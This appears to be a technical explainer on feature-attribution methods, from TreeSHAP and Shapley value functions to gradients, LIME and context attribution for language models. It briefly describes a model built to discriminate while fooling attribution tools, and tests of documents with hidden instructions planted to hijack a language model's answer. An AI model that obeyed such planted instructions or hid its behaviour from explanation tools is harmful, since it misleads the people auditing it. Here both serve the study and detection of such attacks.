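| Income, 1,000 trees | 7.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| House prices, 1,000 trees | 29.0 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
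| Clothing images, 10,000 trees | 51.8 | 5.6 | 14.1 | 2.4 |

The median speed-up across all 12 models was 3.8-fold on an ordinary processor. The gain hardly matters for the smallest models, because the old method already took only a few thousandths of a second. The speed-up was larger, at 4 to 58 times, for scores assigned to pairs of features, but on a graphics processor the new method was slower for three of the 11 models compared.

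The improvement in accuracy may matter more for very deep trees. On the hardest test model, TreeSHAP became unstable beyond a depth of 32, and its scores no longer reliably added up to the output. This happens because TreeSHAP adds and subtracts very large numbers that nearly cancel, which magnifies rounding errors. The new method avoids such cancellation. XGBoost's developers have adopted the new method's CPU version as the library's standard code for these scores.

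*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same integral to any model whose value function is a sum of products, which includes trees and some survival models. The user sets the largest acceptable error, and the program calculates in advance how many values of *p* guarantee staying within it, apart from rounding error. In a survival model with 396,065 features, computing exact scores took about five minutes per case on a graphics processor. Allowing an error of one millionth cut this to 0.36 seconds.

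For tree ensembles, the faster algorithms for path-dependent scores compute the same quantity as the original algorithm, so any fault in its value function also affects their scores.

### Same function, different scores

Tree B returns the same output as Tree A for every applicant, and the lender trained both on the same 100 records. Path-dependent TreeSHAP nevertheless gives our applicant different scores:

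| Quantity | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Value with nothing known | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Value with late payments known | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Value with debt known | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Value with both known | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Score for late payments | +0.24 | +0.13 |
| Score for debt | +0.14 | +0.25 |

The difference comes from the two middle rows. Tree B tests debt first, so when debt is known, the program averages over the 30 people with high debt, 20 of whom have late payments, and gets 13/30, or 0.43. Tree A tests late payments first, before the known debt can narrow the group. The program therefore uses the 40% share of late payers among all 100 people, rather than the 67% share among people with high debt, and gets 0.30. So the layout of the tree determines whether the calculation accounts for the link between the two features.

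This can make the main reason for refusing an applicant depend on whether someone else repaid a loan. As the previous section showed, if one more person with late payments and low debt had repaid, the program would have tested debt first. Our applicant's risk would still be 0.60, but late payments would score +0.12 and debt +0.27. A refusal letter that listed the larger factor first would then put debt before late payments, reversing the current order.

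Filom and colleagues show that the problem is general. They prove that path-dependent scores depend on more than the model's outputs, and that even with unlimited data the scores need not approach either of the two standard definitions, which fill in the unknown features with or without regard to the known ones. In one of their examples, two equivalent trees are almost tied on impurity, so training could easily produce either, yet the top-ranked feature differs between them in at least 27% of cases. Saabas's method has the same defect. Path-dependent scores don't depend on the tree's layout if the features are independent, as in the coin-flip example, but the features of a loan application rarely are.

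Even the sign of a feature's score can differ between equivalent trees. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that returns 10 when two features are both low or both high, and −5 when they differ. The features usually agree, so the average output is 7. For a case in which both are low, one tree gives the first feature +4.25 and an equivalent tree gives it −1.25, so the feature appears to raise the output in one tree and lower it in the other. More data would not resolve the disagreement, because these are the scores the two trees would approach with unlimited records.

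An ensemble can reduce this effect by averaging trees with different layouts. If the lender averaged Tree A and Tree B, each feature would score about +0.19. But training doesn't ensure an even mixture, and evidence from real data suggests the problem often remains. Liu and colleagues trained boosted models on 96 public datasets and measured the average size of the leading effects of single features and combinations. In 33 of them, the path-dependent calculation differed by more than 30% from a reference that uses only the model's outputs and the records. For Californian house prices, it put the average effect of latitude at about $53,500, compared with $93,500 from the reference. These figures describe whole models, so they don't show how often the main reason for an individual decision would change.

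### Removing the dependence on layout

One remedy is to choose a value function that depends only on the model's output, such as the marginal one, which fills in the unknown features from the data regardless of the known ones. The second version of TreeSHAP does this with a sample of background records, but the computation it needs grows with the size of the sample. Liu and colleagues get +1.5 from both trees this way in their example with the changing sign.

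Their algorithm, FastPD, speeds up the calculation by sorting the background records through the trees once and storing the counts. In their test, it took 1.3 seconds to explain 8,000 cases against 8,000 background records, while the existing version took 295 seconds. Filom and colleagues found another shortcut for CatBoost, a boosting library whose trees use the same test at every point on a level. For these trees, a program can compute the scores for each leaf in advance and then look them up.

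A user therefore needs to know which version produced a set of scores. XGBoost's built-in function returns path-dependent scores. Filom and colleagues report that the second version was the default in shap, a widely used package for computing them.

Bénard proposes a different remedy, TreeHFD, which gives combinations of features their own terms. It is based on the Hoeffding decomposition, which writes a model's output as a constant plus one term for each feature, each pair of features, and so on. Many such sums are possible, so the decomposition picks one by requiring each single-feature term to average zero, and each pair's term to average zero among all cases that share a value of either feature. This keeps the pair's term from including anything that one feature could account for alone.

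For our applicant, the decomposition is

$$0.60 = 0.22 + 0.14 + 0.15 + 0.09,$$

with 0.14 for late payments, 0.15 for debt and 0.09 for the combination. Trees A and B give the same result.

TreeHFD computes the terms for an ensemble one tree at a time. It divides every feature's range at all the cut-offs the tree uses, which forms a grid. It then finds the cell values that best reproduce the tree's output and satisfy the conditions on a sample of records. Finally, it adds the results across trees. Two equivalent ensembles with different cut-offs could still get slightly different terms, because the grid only approximates how the records are distributed.

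Bénard tested this on nine public datasets. Terms for single features and pairs were enough to reproduce the ensembles' outputs with an error of at most 3% of their variance. TreeHFD's pair terms were also nearly uncorrelated with the terms for their individual features. The highest such correlation was 0.07 or less in every dataset with a reported figure, compared with 0.13 to 0.90 for TreeSHAP. On the house-price data, TreeHFD showed a clear peak at the longitude of the San Francisco Bay Area. TreeSHAP largely missed this peak because it mixed the effect of longitude alone with the joint effect of longitude and latitude.

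In a simulation where the correct terms were known, TreeHFD's total error fell from 1.94 with 100 records to 0.14 with 10,000, while TreeSHAP's stayed at about 1.2 from 1,000 records onwards. The comparison favours TreeHFD because TreeSHAP was not designed to estimate these terms, but it does show that more data won't make TreeSHAP's values converge to them.

The computation TreeHFD needs grows exponentially with tree depth, so Bénard prunes the deep trees of random forests first, which makes the explanation less exact. TreeHFD also needs access to the trees, which some commercial software does not provide. A lender that must rank its reasons also has to decide how to treat the separate term for the combination. Splitting the 0.09 evenly would give late payments 0.18 and debt 0.20, but the decomposition does not require an even split.

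## Choosing what a missing input is replaced with

Computing Shapley values for any model requires choosing what to use as its output when a feature is unknown. This choice can determine which feature gets the most credit, so an analyst should make it deliberately rather than let the order of a tree's tests determine it, as happens with path-dependent scores.

### Three value functions

Suppose a model *f* receives a case *x*, and *S* is the set of known features. Let $x_S$ be the case's values for those features, and let $\bar S$ be the set of unknown features. The simplest value function takes the missing values from a single reference case *b*, a fixed baseline:

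$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, b_{\bar S}).$$

The marginal value function, also called interventional, takes the missing values from each record in turn and averages the outputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Here *X* is a randomly chosen record and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. All the missing values come from the same record, so they keep their usual relationships with each other but not with the known features.

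The conditional value function, also called observational, averages only over records that share the case's known values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

With a fixed baseline, the scores depend heavily on the reference person. Suppose the lender compares our applicant with someone who has neither late payments nor high debt and whose risk is 0.10. Adding only late payments raises the output to 0.20, adding only high debt leaves it at 0.10, and adding both raises it to 0.60. Late payments score (0.10 + 0.50)/2 = +0.30 and debt scores (0 + 0.40)/2 = +0.20. If the reference person has late payments but low debt, late payments score 0 and debt scores +0.40, because the two people differ only in debt.

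The totals also differ, at 0.50 and 0.40. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that requiring scores to add up without naming a baseline leads to a contradiction. The example makes this plausible, since one set of scores can't add up to both totals.

For the marginal and conditional versions, the lending table gives these values:

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
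|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Late payments | 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.32 | 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.40 |
| High debt | 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.30 | 1/3 × 0.10 + 2/3 × 0.60 = 0.433 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The marginal column uses the shares among all 100 people, of whom 30% have high debt and 40% have late payments. The conditional column uses the shares among people like the applicant: half of the late payers have high debt, and two-thirds of the people with high debt have late payments. Averaging over the two orders gives the scores:

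| Feature | Marginal score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | (0.10 + 0.30)/2 = +0.20 | (0.180 + 0.167)/2 = +0.17 |
| High debt | (0.08 + 0.28)/2 = +0.18 | (0.213 + 0.200)/2 = +0.21 |

Both pairs add up to 0.38, but the main factor differs between them. The path-dependent scores also follow from the table, because Tree A uses the conditional value for late payments and the marginal value for debt, and Tree B does the reverse.

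The marginal scores also equal the average of the fixed-baseline scores over all the records, so an analyst who uses the marginal version must still choose which records to include. If the lender used only the 60 people without late payments, whom a cut-off of 0.15 would approve, late payments would score +0.33 and debt +0.17.

### The case for each average

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal version. They treat a model's inputs as the causes of its output, whatever causes what in the outside world. To make this precise, they distinguish a fact about a person, such as actual debt, from the entry that the program receives. An experimenter can set the entry for late payments to "yes" without touching the entry for debt, so the debt entry should keep the distribution it has among all applicants. In the notation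 of causal inference,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where *Y* is the output and "do" marks values that someone sets rather than observes. The right-hand side is the marginal value function.

By contrast, observing that a real applicant has late payments raises the chance of high debt from 30% to 50%. The conditional value of 0.40 therefore mixes the effect of late payments with the effect of the debt that often accompanies them.

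The dispute began when Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. They defined the scores with conditional averages, but these were hard to compute, so they approximated them with marginal averages, as if the features were independent. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the marginal averages were the right choice and warned other researchers against trying to improve the approximation with better conditional estimates.

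They also ran experiments on linear models, which multiply each feature by a coefficient and add up the results. They defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the average, and the marginal scores came closer to this than the conditional scores did. This adds little to the argument, because that formula is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model, and anyone who prefers the conditional version would reject it as the definition of a true contribution.

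The main objection to the marginal version is that it runs the model on cases that never occur, such as the 20-year-old with 30 years in a job. The training data contained nothing like these cases, so the model's output for them is an extrapolation that nobody has checked. The conditional version avoids such cases but is harder to compute. Counting matching records is enough for two yes/no features, but with a dozen columns of amounts and dates, hardly any records match on several values at once. Sarpong and Commey describe methods that fit a second model to supply realistic values, and note that this model needs checking too.

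### A feature the model never reads

The difference is clear when one feature copies another. Suppose again that the people with payday loans are exactly those with high debt, but the lending model never uses the payday-loan column.

The marginal version gives payday loans a score of zero, because changing that entry never changes the output. The scores for late payments and debt stay at +0.20 and +0.18.

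In the conditional version, knowing about the payday loans is as informative as knowing about the debt. The three features can be revealed in six orders. In two of them, payday loans come first and add 0.213. In one, they come after late payments but before debt and add 0.200. In the other three, they come after debt and add nothing. Their score is therefore (2 × 0.213 + 0.200)/6 = +0.10, about half of what debt had before. Debt also gets +0.10. Late payments stay at +0.17 and are now the top factor, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

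Janzing and colleagues use an even simpler model, which returns its first input and ignores an exact copy of it, to prove that a feature can have a non-zero conditional score even if the model doesn't depend on it. This is consistent with the null-player axiom, because the axiom applies to the value function, and the conditional value function changes when the copy becomes known.

The marginal version's own weakness is that it can score a feature differently for two models that give every past applicant the same output. Suppose a second model reads both columns and returns the usual risk when they agree. When they disagree, it returns 0 for people with late payments and 1 for everyone else. The columns agree for all 100 past applicants, so both models give the same outputs for them. But the marginal version pairs our applicant's high debt with other people's lack of payday loans, so late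 payments score +0.20 under the first model and −0.02 under the second. The conditional scores are the same for both models.

A trained model is unlikely to behave this way by accident, but someone could build one that does. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates against real people but not in the unrealistic cases that some attribution programs generate, so the explanations look harmless.

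The marginal version therefore shows which entries the program responds to and how strongly, while the conditional version shows how much knowing something about an applicant changes the output one would expect. The marginal version is the better choice for a refusal letter, because payday loans can't be a reason for refusal if the model never reads them. It can't show whether the outputs vary with something the model was never given, because it always returns zero for such a feature.

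This difference was central to the Apple Card dispute. In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that the card had offered him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, replied that it did not know applicants' gender when it made its decisions. If so, a marginal attribution would have given gender a score of zero. But the inputs the bank did use might have been proxies for gender, linked to it closely enough that men and women got different results anyway. A conditional attribution could detect such a link.

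Even then, a non-zero score would not prove discrimination. It could also arise if men and women had different credit histories on average and the bank treated equal histories equally. New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. It reported in March 2021 that women and men with similar credit characteristics generally had similar outcomes, and that it had found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. Answering the question required this comparison between similar applicants, which neither kind of Shapley score provides.

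### Credit for features that make no difference

Both versions can also give credit to a feature that the model reads but that makes no difference in the given case. The model assigns a risk of 0.10 to any applicant with no late payments, whatever their debt. If such an applicant has high debt, debt still scores +0.04 in the marginal version and +0.11 in the conditional one, because high debt raises the expected risk when late payments are unknown.

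Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva regard this as a fundamental flaw. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), they call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason for the output, and irrelevant otherwise. They prove that Shapley scores can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A model has two yes/no features. If the first is "yes", the output is 1. If the first is "no", the output is 1.5 when the second is "yes" and −0.5 when it is "no". For a case with two "yes" answers, the first feature alone guarantees the output, so the second is irrelevant. If all four possible inputs are equally likely, the values are:

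| Known features | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| First | 1.00 |
| Second | 1.25 |
| Both | 1.00 |

The first feature adds 0.25 if it is revealed first and subtracts 0.25 if it is revealed second, so it scores 0. The second feature adds 0.50 if it is revealed first and nothing if it is revealed second, so it scores +0.25 and gets all the credit, even though it is irrelevant. Choosing between the marginal and conditional versions would not help, because the features are independent here, so the two versions agree.

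*Explainability is Not a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2024) gives a similar example, using a tree that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student takes up. The tree predicts 1 for every honours student. For one such student, honours status scores 0, while two irrelevant features score 0.08 and −0.50. When two of the predictions for other students are changed from 4 and 7 to 2 and 3, honours status becomes the top feature at 0.28, although the tree still predicts 1 for every honours student.

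To see how common such results are, the two researchers checked every possible yes/no function of four yes/no features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at least one case for 61.7% of the functions, and ranked first in at least one case for 1.9%. These figures overstate how often this happens, because a function counts if any one of its 16 cases shows the problem. Marques-Silva reports totals that imply an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in at most 10% of cases. Most of the functions also resemble random tables more than trained models.

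NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, did not accept *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), but the magazine *Communications of the ACM* published the article with the honours students. Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP based on its wide use and the discoveries it has contributed to, and they answer that popularity can't establish rigour.

A better reply is that relevance and Shapley scores measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply and argue that a feature that can't affect the output should have no importance. They add that the smallest set of changes that would alter a decision never includes an irrelevant feature.

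The proofs are correct, but how much they count against Shapley scores depends on what the scores are used for. The scores divide among the features the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output, so outputs for other people necessarily affect them. In the two-feature example, the first feature's score is zero because two opposite effects cancel out. The examples do show that, contrary to two common readings, a feature with a zero score may have played a part, and changing a feature with a high score may not change the output.

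### A corrected score

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but replace the value function with

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the features in } S \text{ are sufficient for the output,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. For the applicant with high debt and no late payments, late payments score 1 and debt scores 0. For our applicant, whose 0.60 requires both features, each scores 0.5.

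These scores always add up to 1, so they don't show how far a feature moved the risk, or in which direction. They can also be the same in very different situations. Under the earlier rule that refuses anyone with either problem, our applicant's two features again score 0.5 each, although fixing only one problem would not reverse the refusal.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) introduces nuSHAP, a program that estimates the corrected scores by sampling. For complex models, it can't check sufficiency over every possible input, so it looks for counterexamples in a sample, such as the training data. This weakens the guarantee, because the known features count as sufficient by default when no other record in the sample shares their values.

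The developers compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and emphasises the top few features. They report "essentially no correlation", but the average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset about flowers to 0.05 on an insurance dataset and 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. Scores with different definitions would be expected to produce different rankings, so low overlap doesn't show which ranking is better. nuSHAP took an average of 49 seconds per digit image, compared with 281 for SHAP, but it was slower than SHAP on several small tables. In July 2026, Marques-Silva still described it as a prototype.

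### Choosing and reporting a baseline

An analyst can settle these choices in the following order:

1. Write down the question and the exact output to explain. A risk of 0.60, its log-odds and the decision to refuse are different outputs and can have different scores.
2. Choose the people to compare the case with. "Why is this applicant riskier than average?" calls for all applicants, while "Why was this applicant refused when others were approved?" calls for approved ones.
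3. Choose the value function. For tables of data, Sarpong and Commey recommend the marginal version by default. They suggest discussing the conditional version as well when features are linked by their definitions, as when one column is calculated from another.
4. Recompute the scores with the other value function and at least one other comparison group. If the main reason changes, report that too, since another analyst could reasonably have made the other choice.
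5. Record the choices alongside the scores.

For the last step, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist. It covers the output, the baseline, the value function, how the analyst defined and grouped the features, how the program sampled them, which axioms hold, how large the approximation error is, what tests the scores have passed and which known problems apply. Their worked example is a credit model with 14 input features and 1,000 reference records. The known problems they list include a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio.

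For our applicant, a short version could read:

> The predicted risk of default is 0.60, which is 0.38 above the average for all 100 past applicants. Late payments account for 0.20 of the difference and high debt for 0.18. These are exact Shapley values with a marginal value function, based on all 100 records. The two features tend to occur together, and a conditional value function would put high debt first, at 0.21, and late payments second, at 0.17.

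## Tracing a neural network's output to its inputs

Shapley values can be used to explain any model, including a neural network, but computing them requires running the network many times, and its inputs may be thousands of pixels or words. Researchers have therefore developed methods that need less computation, and many of these use the network's internal calculations. Some newer methods also try to identify the steps between the input and the output.

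### Why there is no path to read

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write a network with *m* layers as

$$f(x) = W^m \phi\bigl(W^{m-1}\phi(\dots\phi(W^1x + c^1)\dots) + c^{m-1}\bigr) + c^m.$$

Each *W* is a grid of learned weights and each *c* a list of learned constants. The function φ is usually a simple one like ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Every input feature enters the sums of the first layer, whose results enter the sums of the second, and so on. Every case goes through all the layers, whereas a decision tree applies only the tests on the case's path.

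We can write the lending model as a small network too. Let *L* be 1 for late payments and *D* be 1 for high debt, with 0 for "no" in both cases. Then

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(L + D - 1), \qquad f = 0.10 + 0.10L + 0.40h.$$

The internal value *h*, a hidden neuron, is 1 if the applicant has both problems and 0 otherwise, so the network returns the same four risks as the table.

Large networks are too big to read the way this one can be, and their inputs often mean little individually. A pixel of a given brightness could belong to a tumour or to healthy tissue, and the effect of the word "not" depends on the words around it. Even if every pixel's score is correct, someone still has to work out what the high-scoring pixels depict.

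### Gradients

The attribution method that takes the least computation uses gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes very slightly. One forward and one backward pass through the network produce the gradients for all inputs, however many there are. For our applicant, late payments have a gradient of 0.50, because they add to the output both directly and through *h*, and debt has a gradient of 0.40. These match the drops in risk from removing each problem alone, so they aren't shares of the output either.

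Gradients can also miss an important input entirely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

This output rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays there. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, so *x* gets no credit, even though raising it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. This problem is called saturation. An input can get a score near zero because it is already large enough that raising it further barely changes the output.

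Two common variants make gradients easier to read for images. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Grad-CAM uses the gradients at a late layer, where each position corresponds to a region of the image, so it produces a coarse map of regions instead of a score for each pixel.

### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with saturation by starting from a baseline *b* and averaging the gradients on the straight line from there to the case:

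$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(b + \alpha(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, the full rise in the output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the case and the baseline. A program approximates the integral by computing gradients at 20 to 300 points.

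The result depends on the baseline, as it does for Shapley values:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Average gradient | Score for *x* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 2/3 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline, because the network's output for it is close to zero. But a black pixel matches this baseline, so its score is zero however the network uses it. If the warning sign on a scan is a dark patch, its pixels will therefore score zero or close to it. Sarpong and Commey list alternatives, including a blurred copy of the image, the average training image, and an average over many real baselines, which is similar to the marginal value function.

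For our applicant, with a baseline of no late payments and low debt, late payments get +0.30 and debt gets +0.20. These happen to equal the Shapley values for the same baseline. The two methods give different results for the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂) when the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the line. Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

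They also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies certain axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove that four other sets of axioms each identify Integrated Gradients uniquely within a class of methods.

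### Passing credit backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and assigns credit backward, layer by layer. It divides each neuron's credit among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its sum. In the lending network, late payments contribute 0.10 to the final sum directly and the hidden neuron contributes 0.40. The basic rule ignores constants, so it divides the 0.60 in the ratio of one to four, giving 0.12 to late payments and 0.48 to the hidden neuron. The two inputs contributed equally to the hidden neuron, so each receives 0.24 from it. In total, late payments receive 0.36 and debt receives 0.24.

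DeepLIFT does the same with differences from a baseline. In the saturation example, raising *x* from 0 to 2 lowers the ReLU's input by 2 and its output by 1. DeepLIFT therefore uses a rate of 1/2, where the gradient would be 0, and gives *x* the full score of 1. Both methods need about as much computation as a gradient.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that these scores can depend on how a network computes its function. Consider two networks whose inputs *a* and *b* are never negative:

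$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1 - b) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1) - b\bigr).$$

The two networks always give the same output. For *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, with a baseline of 0 for both inputs, that output is 1. DeepLIFT's standard rule attributes +1.5 to *a* and −0.5 to *b* in the first network, but +2 and −1 in the second. Integrated Gradients gives +1.5 and −0.5 in both. Sarpong and Commey list this DeepLIFT rule as independent of the implementation, but it isn't in general, as this example shows. They also report that guided backpropagation, an older backward rule, produces much the same picture even after the network's weights are replaced with random numbers, a fault that randomisation tests can catch.

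### Removing parts of the input and imitating the network locally

Removal methods need no access to the network's internals. For an image, a program covers one patch at a time, usually with a neutral colour such as grey, and records how far the output falls. A 100-by-100-pixel image with 10-by-10 patches takes 100 runs, plus one for the original. The network may never have seen images with grey squares, so the square itself may cause part of the fall. Like any method that changes one thing at a time, this one can also miss evidence that appears twice in the image, because one copy stays visible when the other is covered.

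LIME removes many parts at random instead, and fits a simple model to the results:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, each with a random selection of parts removed.
2. Run the network on every copy.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the output from which parts are present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.
4. Use the formula's coefficients as the scores.

KernelSHAP follows the same steps but chooses the weights so that the coefficients are Shapley values. With *n* parts, a copy that keeps *k* of them gets the weight

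$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}.$$

The formula must also match the outputs with every part removed and with every part present. Using all possible copies gives exact Shapley values, but each additional part doubles the number of copies, so programs use a sample. For our applicant there are only four copies, and KernelSHAP with the marginal value function returns the same +0.20 and +0.18 as before.

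One way to compare the methods is to give the lender a second network, whose hidden neuron is ReLU(2*L* + *D* − 2). It returns the same risk as the first network for all four kinds of applicant. These are the scores for our applicant, with late payments first and debt second:

| Method | First network | Second network | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.90, 0.40 | One forward and one backward pass |
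| Integrated Gradients | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.37, 0.13 | 20 to 300 gradients |
| LRP, basic rule | 0.36, 0.24 | 0.44, 0.16 | One forward and one backward pass |
| DeepLIFT | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.37, 0.13 | One forward and one backward pass |
| Removing one problem at a time | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.40 | One run per part |
| KernelSHAP, marginal | 0.20, 0.18 | 0.20, 0.18 | One run per altered copy and background record |

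The first four methods can give different attributions for two networks that produce the same output for every possible applicant. Gradients and Integrated Gradients depend on the output for values between "yes" and "no", which no applicant has, and the two backward rules depend on the network's internal sums. Words have the same problem, because a network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the points between a word and an all-zero baseline don't correspond to any word. Removal is therefore easier to interpret for yes/no features and words. The case for using gradients is stronger for images, where slightly different pixel values are possible and removing every pixel separately would take too long.

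### Choosing which output of a language model to explain

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each possible next token. It writes an answer by choosing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. An analyst can therefore explain one token, one sentence or the whole answer, usually by explaining the probability that the model would write it.

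These choices can lead to different scores. Suppose a lender's model reads an applicant's file and answers, "The applicant has missed payments. This makes the loan risky." The usual way to explain the second sentence is to keep the first one in place. The model can then get the missed payments from its own first sentence, so removing the payment record from the file may have little effect on the second sentence.

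Removing a word also affects the rest of the text. Without "not", "has not missed payments" means the opposite. Deleting a name may leave a later "she" referring to someone else. The model recomputes its internal representation of the words that follow, so the change in output includes these side effects. For long documents, researchers often remove whole sentences, which at least leaves the others grammatical.

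### Attributing an answer to passages in its context

Many systems give a language model documents to use in its answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) finds the passages that led the model to write a given statement. It deletes a random half or so of the sentences, measures the probability the model now assigns to the original statement, and repeats this with other random selections. It then fits a linear formula to the statement's log-odds, as LIME would, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. The penalty works well because a statement typically depends on only a few sentences. In one example with a context of 98 sentences, 32 rounds of deletion were enough, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98.

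ContextCite looks for the passages that caused a statement, whether or not they support it. If the file says that the applicant's brother missed three payments and the model attributes them to the applicant, a search for supporting evidence would find nothing, but ContextCite could find the sentence that the model misread. In tests on documents with hidden instructions to hijack the answer, it ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

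At least 32 extra runs per statement is still a lot of computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reduces this with a method called AT2. It uses attention weights, which determine how much information each part of the network, called an attention head, takes from each earlier token. Averaging these weights over all heads predicts the effects of deletions well for some models but badly for others, so AT2 learns from deletions how much to rely on each head. The training takes about 64,000 runs, but each attribution afterwards takes less than half the time of a single run. After about 2,000 statements, AT2 has therefore used less computation in total than a method that needs 32 runs per statement. In the experiments, AT2 was about as accurate as fitting a separate formula to each statement with many deletions.

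Cohen-Wang and colleagues also applied AT2 to a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. A high score for a reasoning step means that removing the step would make the answer less likely, but the step could still be a poor description of how the network reached the answer.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared ContextCite with three other methods. One test removed random sets of passages and measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects on the answer's probability. These were the results for Llama 3 8B, a small open model:

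| Method | Questions about a Wikipedia article | Questions across several documents | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| TracLLM, a search method for long contexts | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| TokenShapley, based on stored examples | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

On Qwen3-32B, a larger model, ContextCite scored 0.90, 0.77 and 0.85. The comparison favours ContextCite because it learns from random deletions much like those in the test. When Trinh and colleagues checked whether the top-ranked passages were necessary and sufficient for a correct answer, TracLLM did best in seven of nine settings.

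They then trained each model further on some of the documents, so that it had already learned part of what the passages contained. The rankings changed considerably, with an overlap before and after training of between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical. The scores also did not show which passages came from documents the model had trained on. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

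Trinh and colleagues conclude that the scores are unfaithful when a model has already learned the content. That conclusion depends on what the scores are supposed to measure. If a model would give the same answer without a passage, a low score correctly measures the passage's effect on the answer. The low score doesn't prove that the passage is irrelevant, though, and deleting it from the list of evidence would be a mistake because a person checking the answer may still need it.

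### Tracing through internal features

Context attribution can identify which sentence an answer relied on, but not how the network got from that sentence to the answer. The steps in between are hard to work out from individual neurons, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second program to re-express the network's activity as internal features. Only a few of these features are active at a time, and many correspond to recognisable concepts.

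Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, use such features to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps behind one output for one prompt. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. **Train a substitute.** A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and blocks called MLPs, which process the information at each token. The substitute learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from internal features. Each feature reads the network's state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
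2. **Fit it to the prompt.** The researchers add error terms that make up for whatever the substitute gets wrong on this prompt. They also hold the attention weights at the values they had in the original run.
3. **Compute the links.** The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of a link is the activity of its source times the weight connecting it to its target. The links into a feature add up exactly to the input it receives before its activation threshold.
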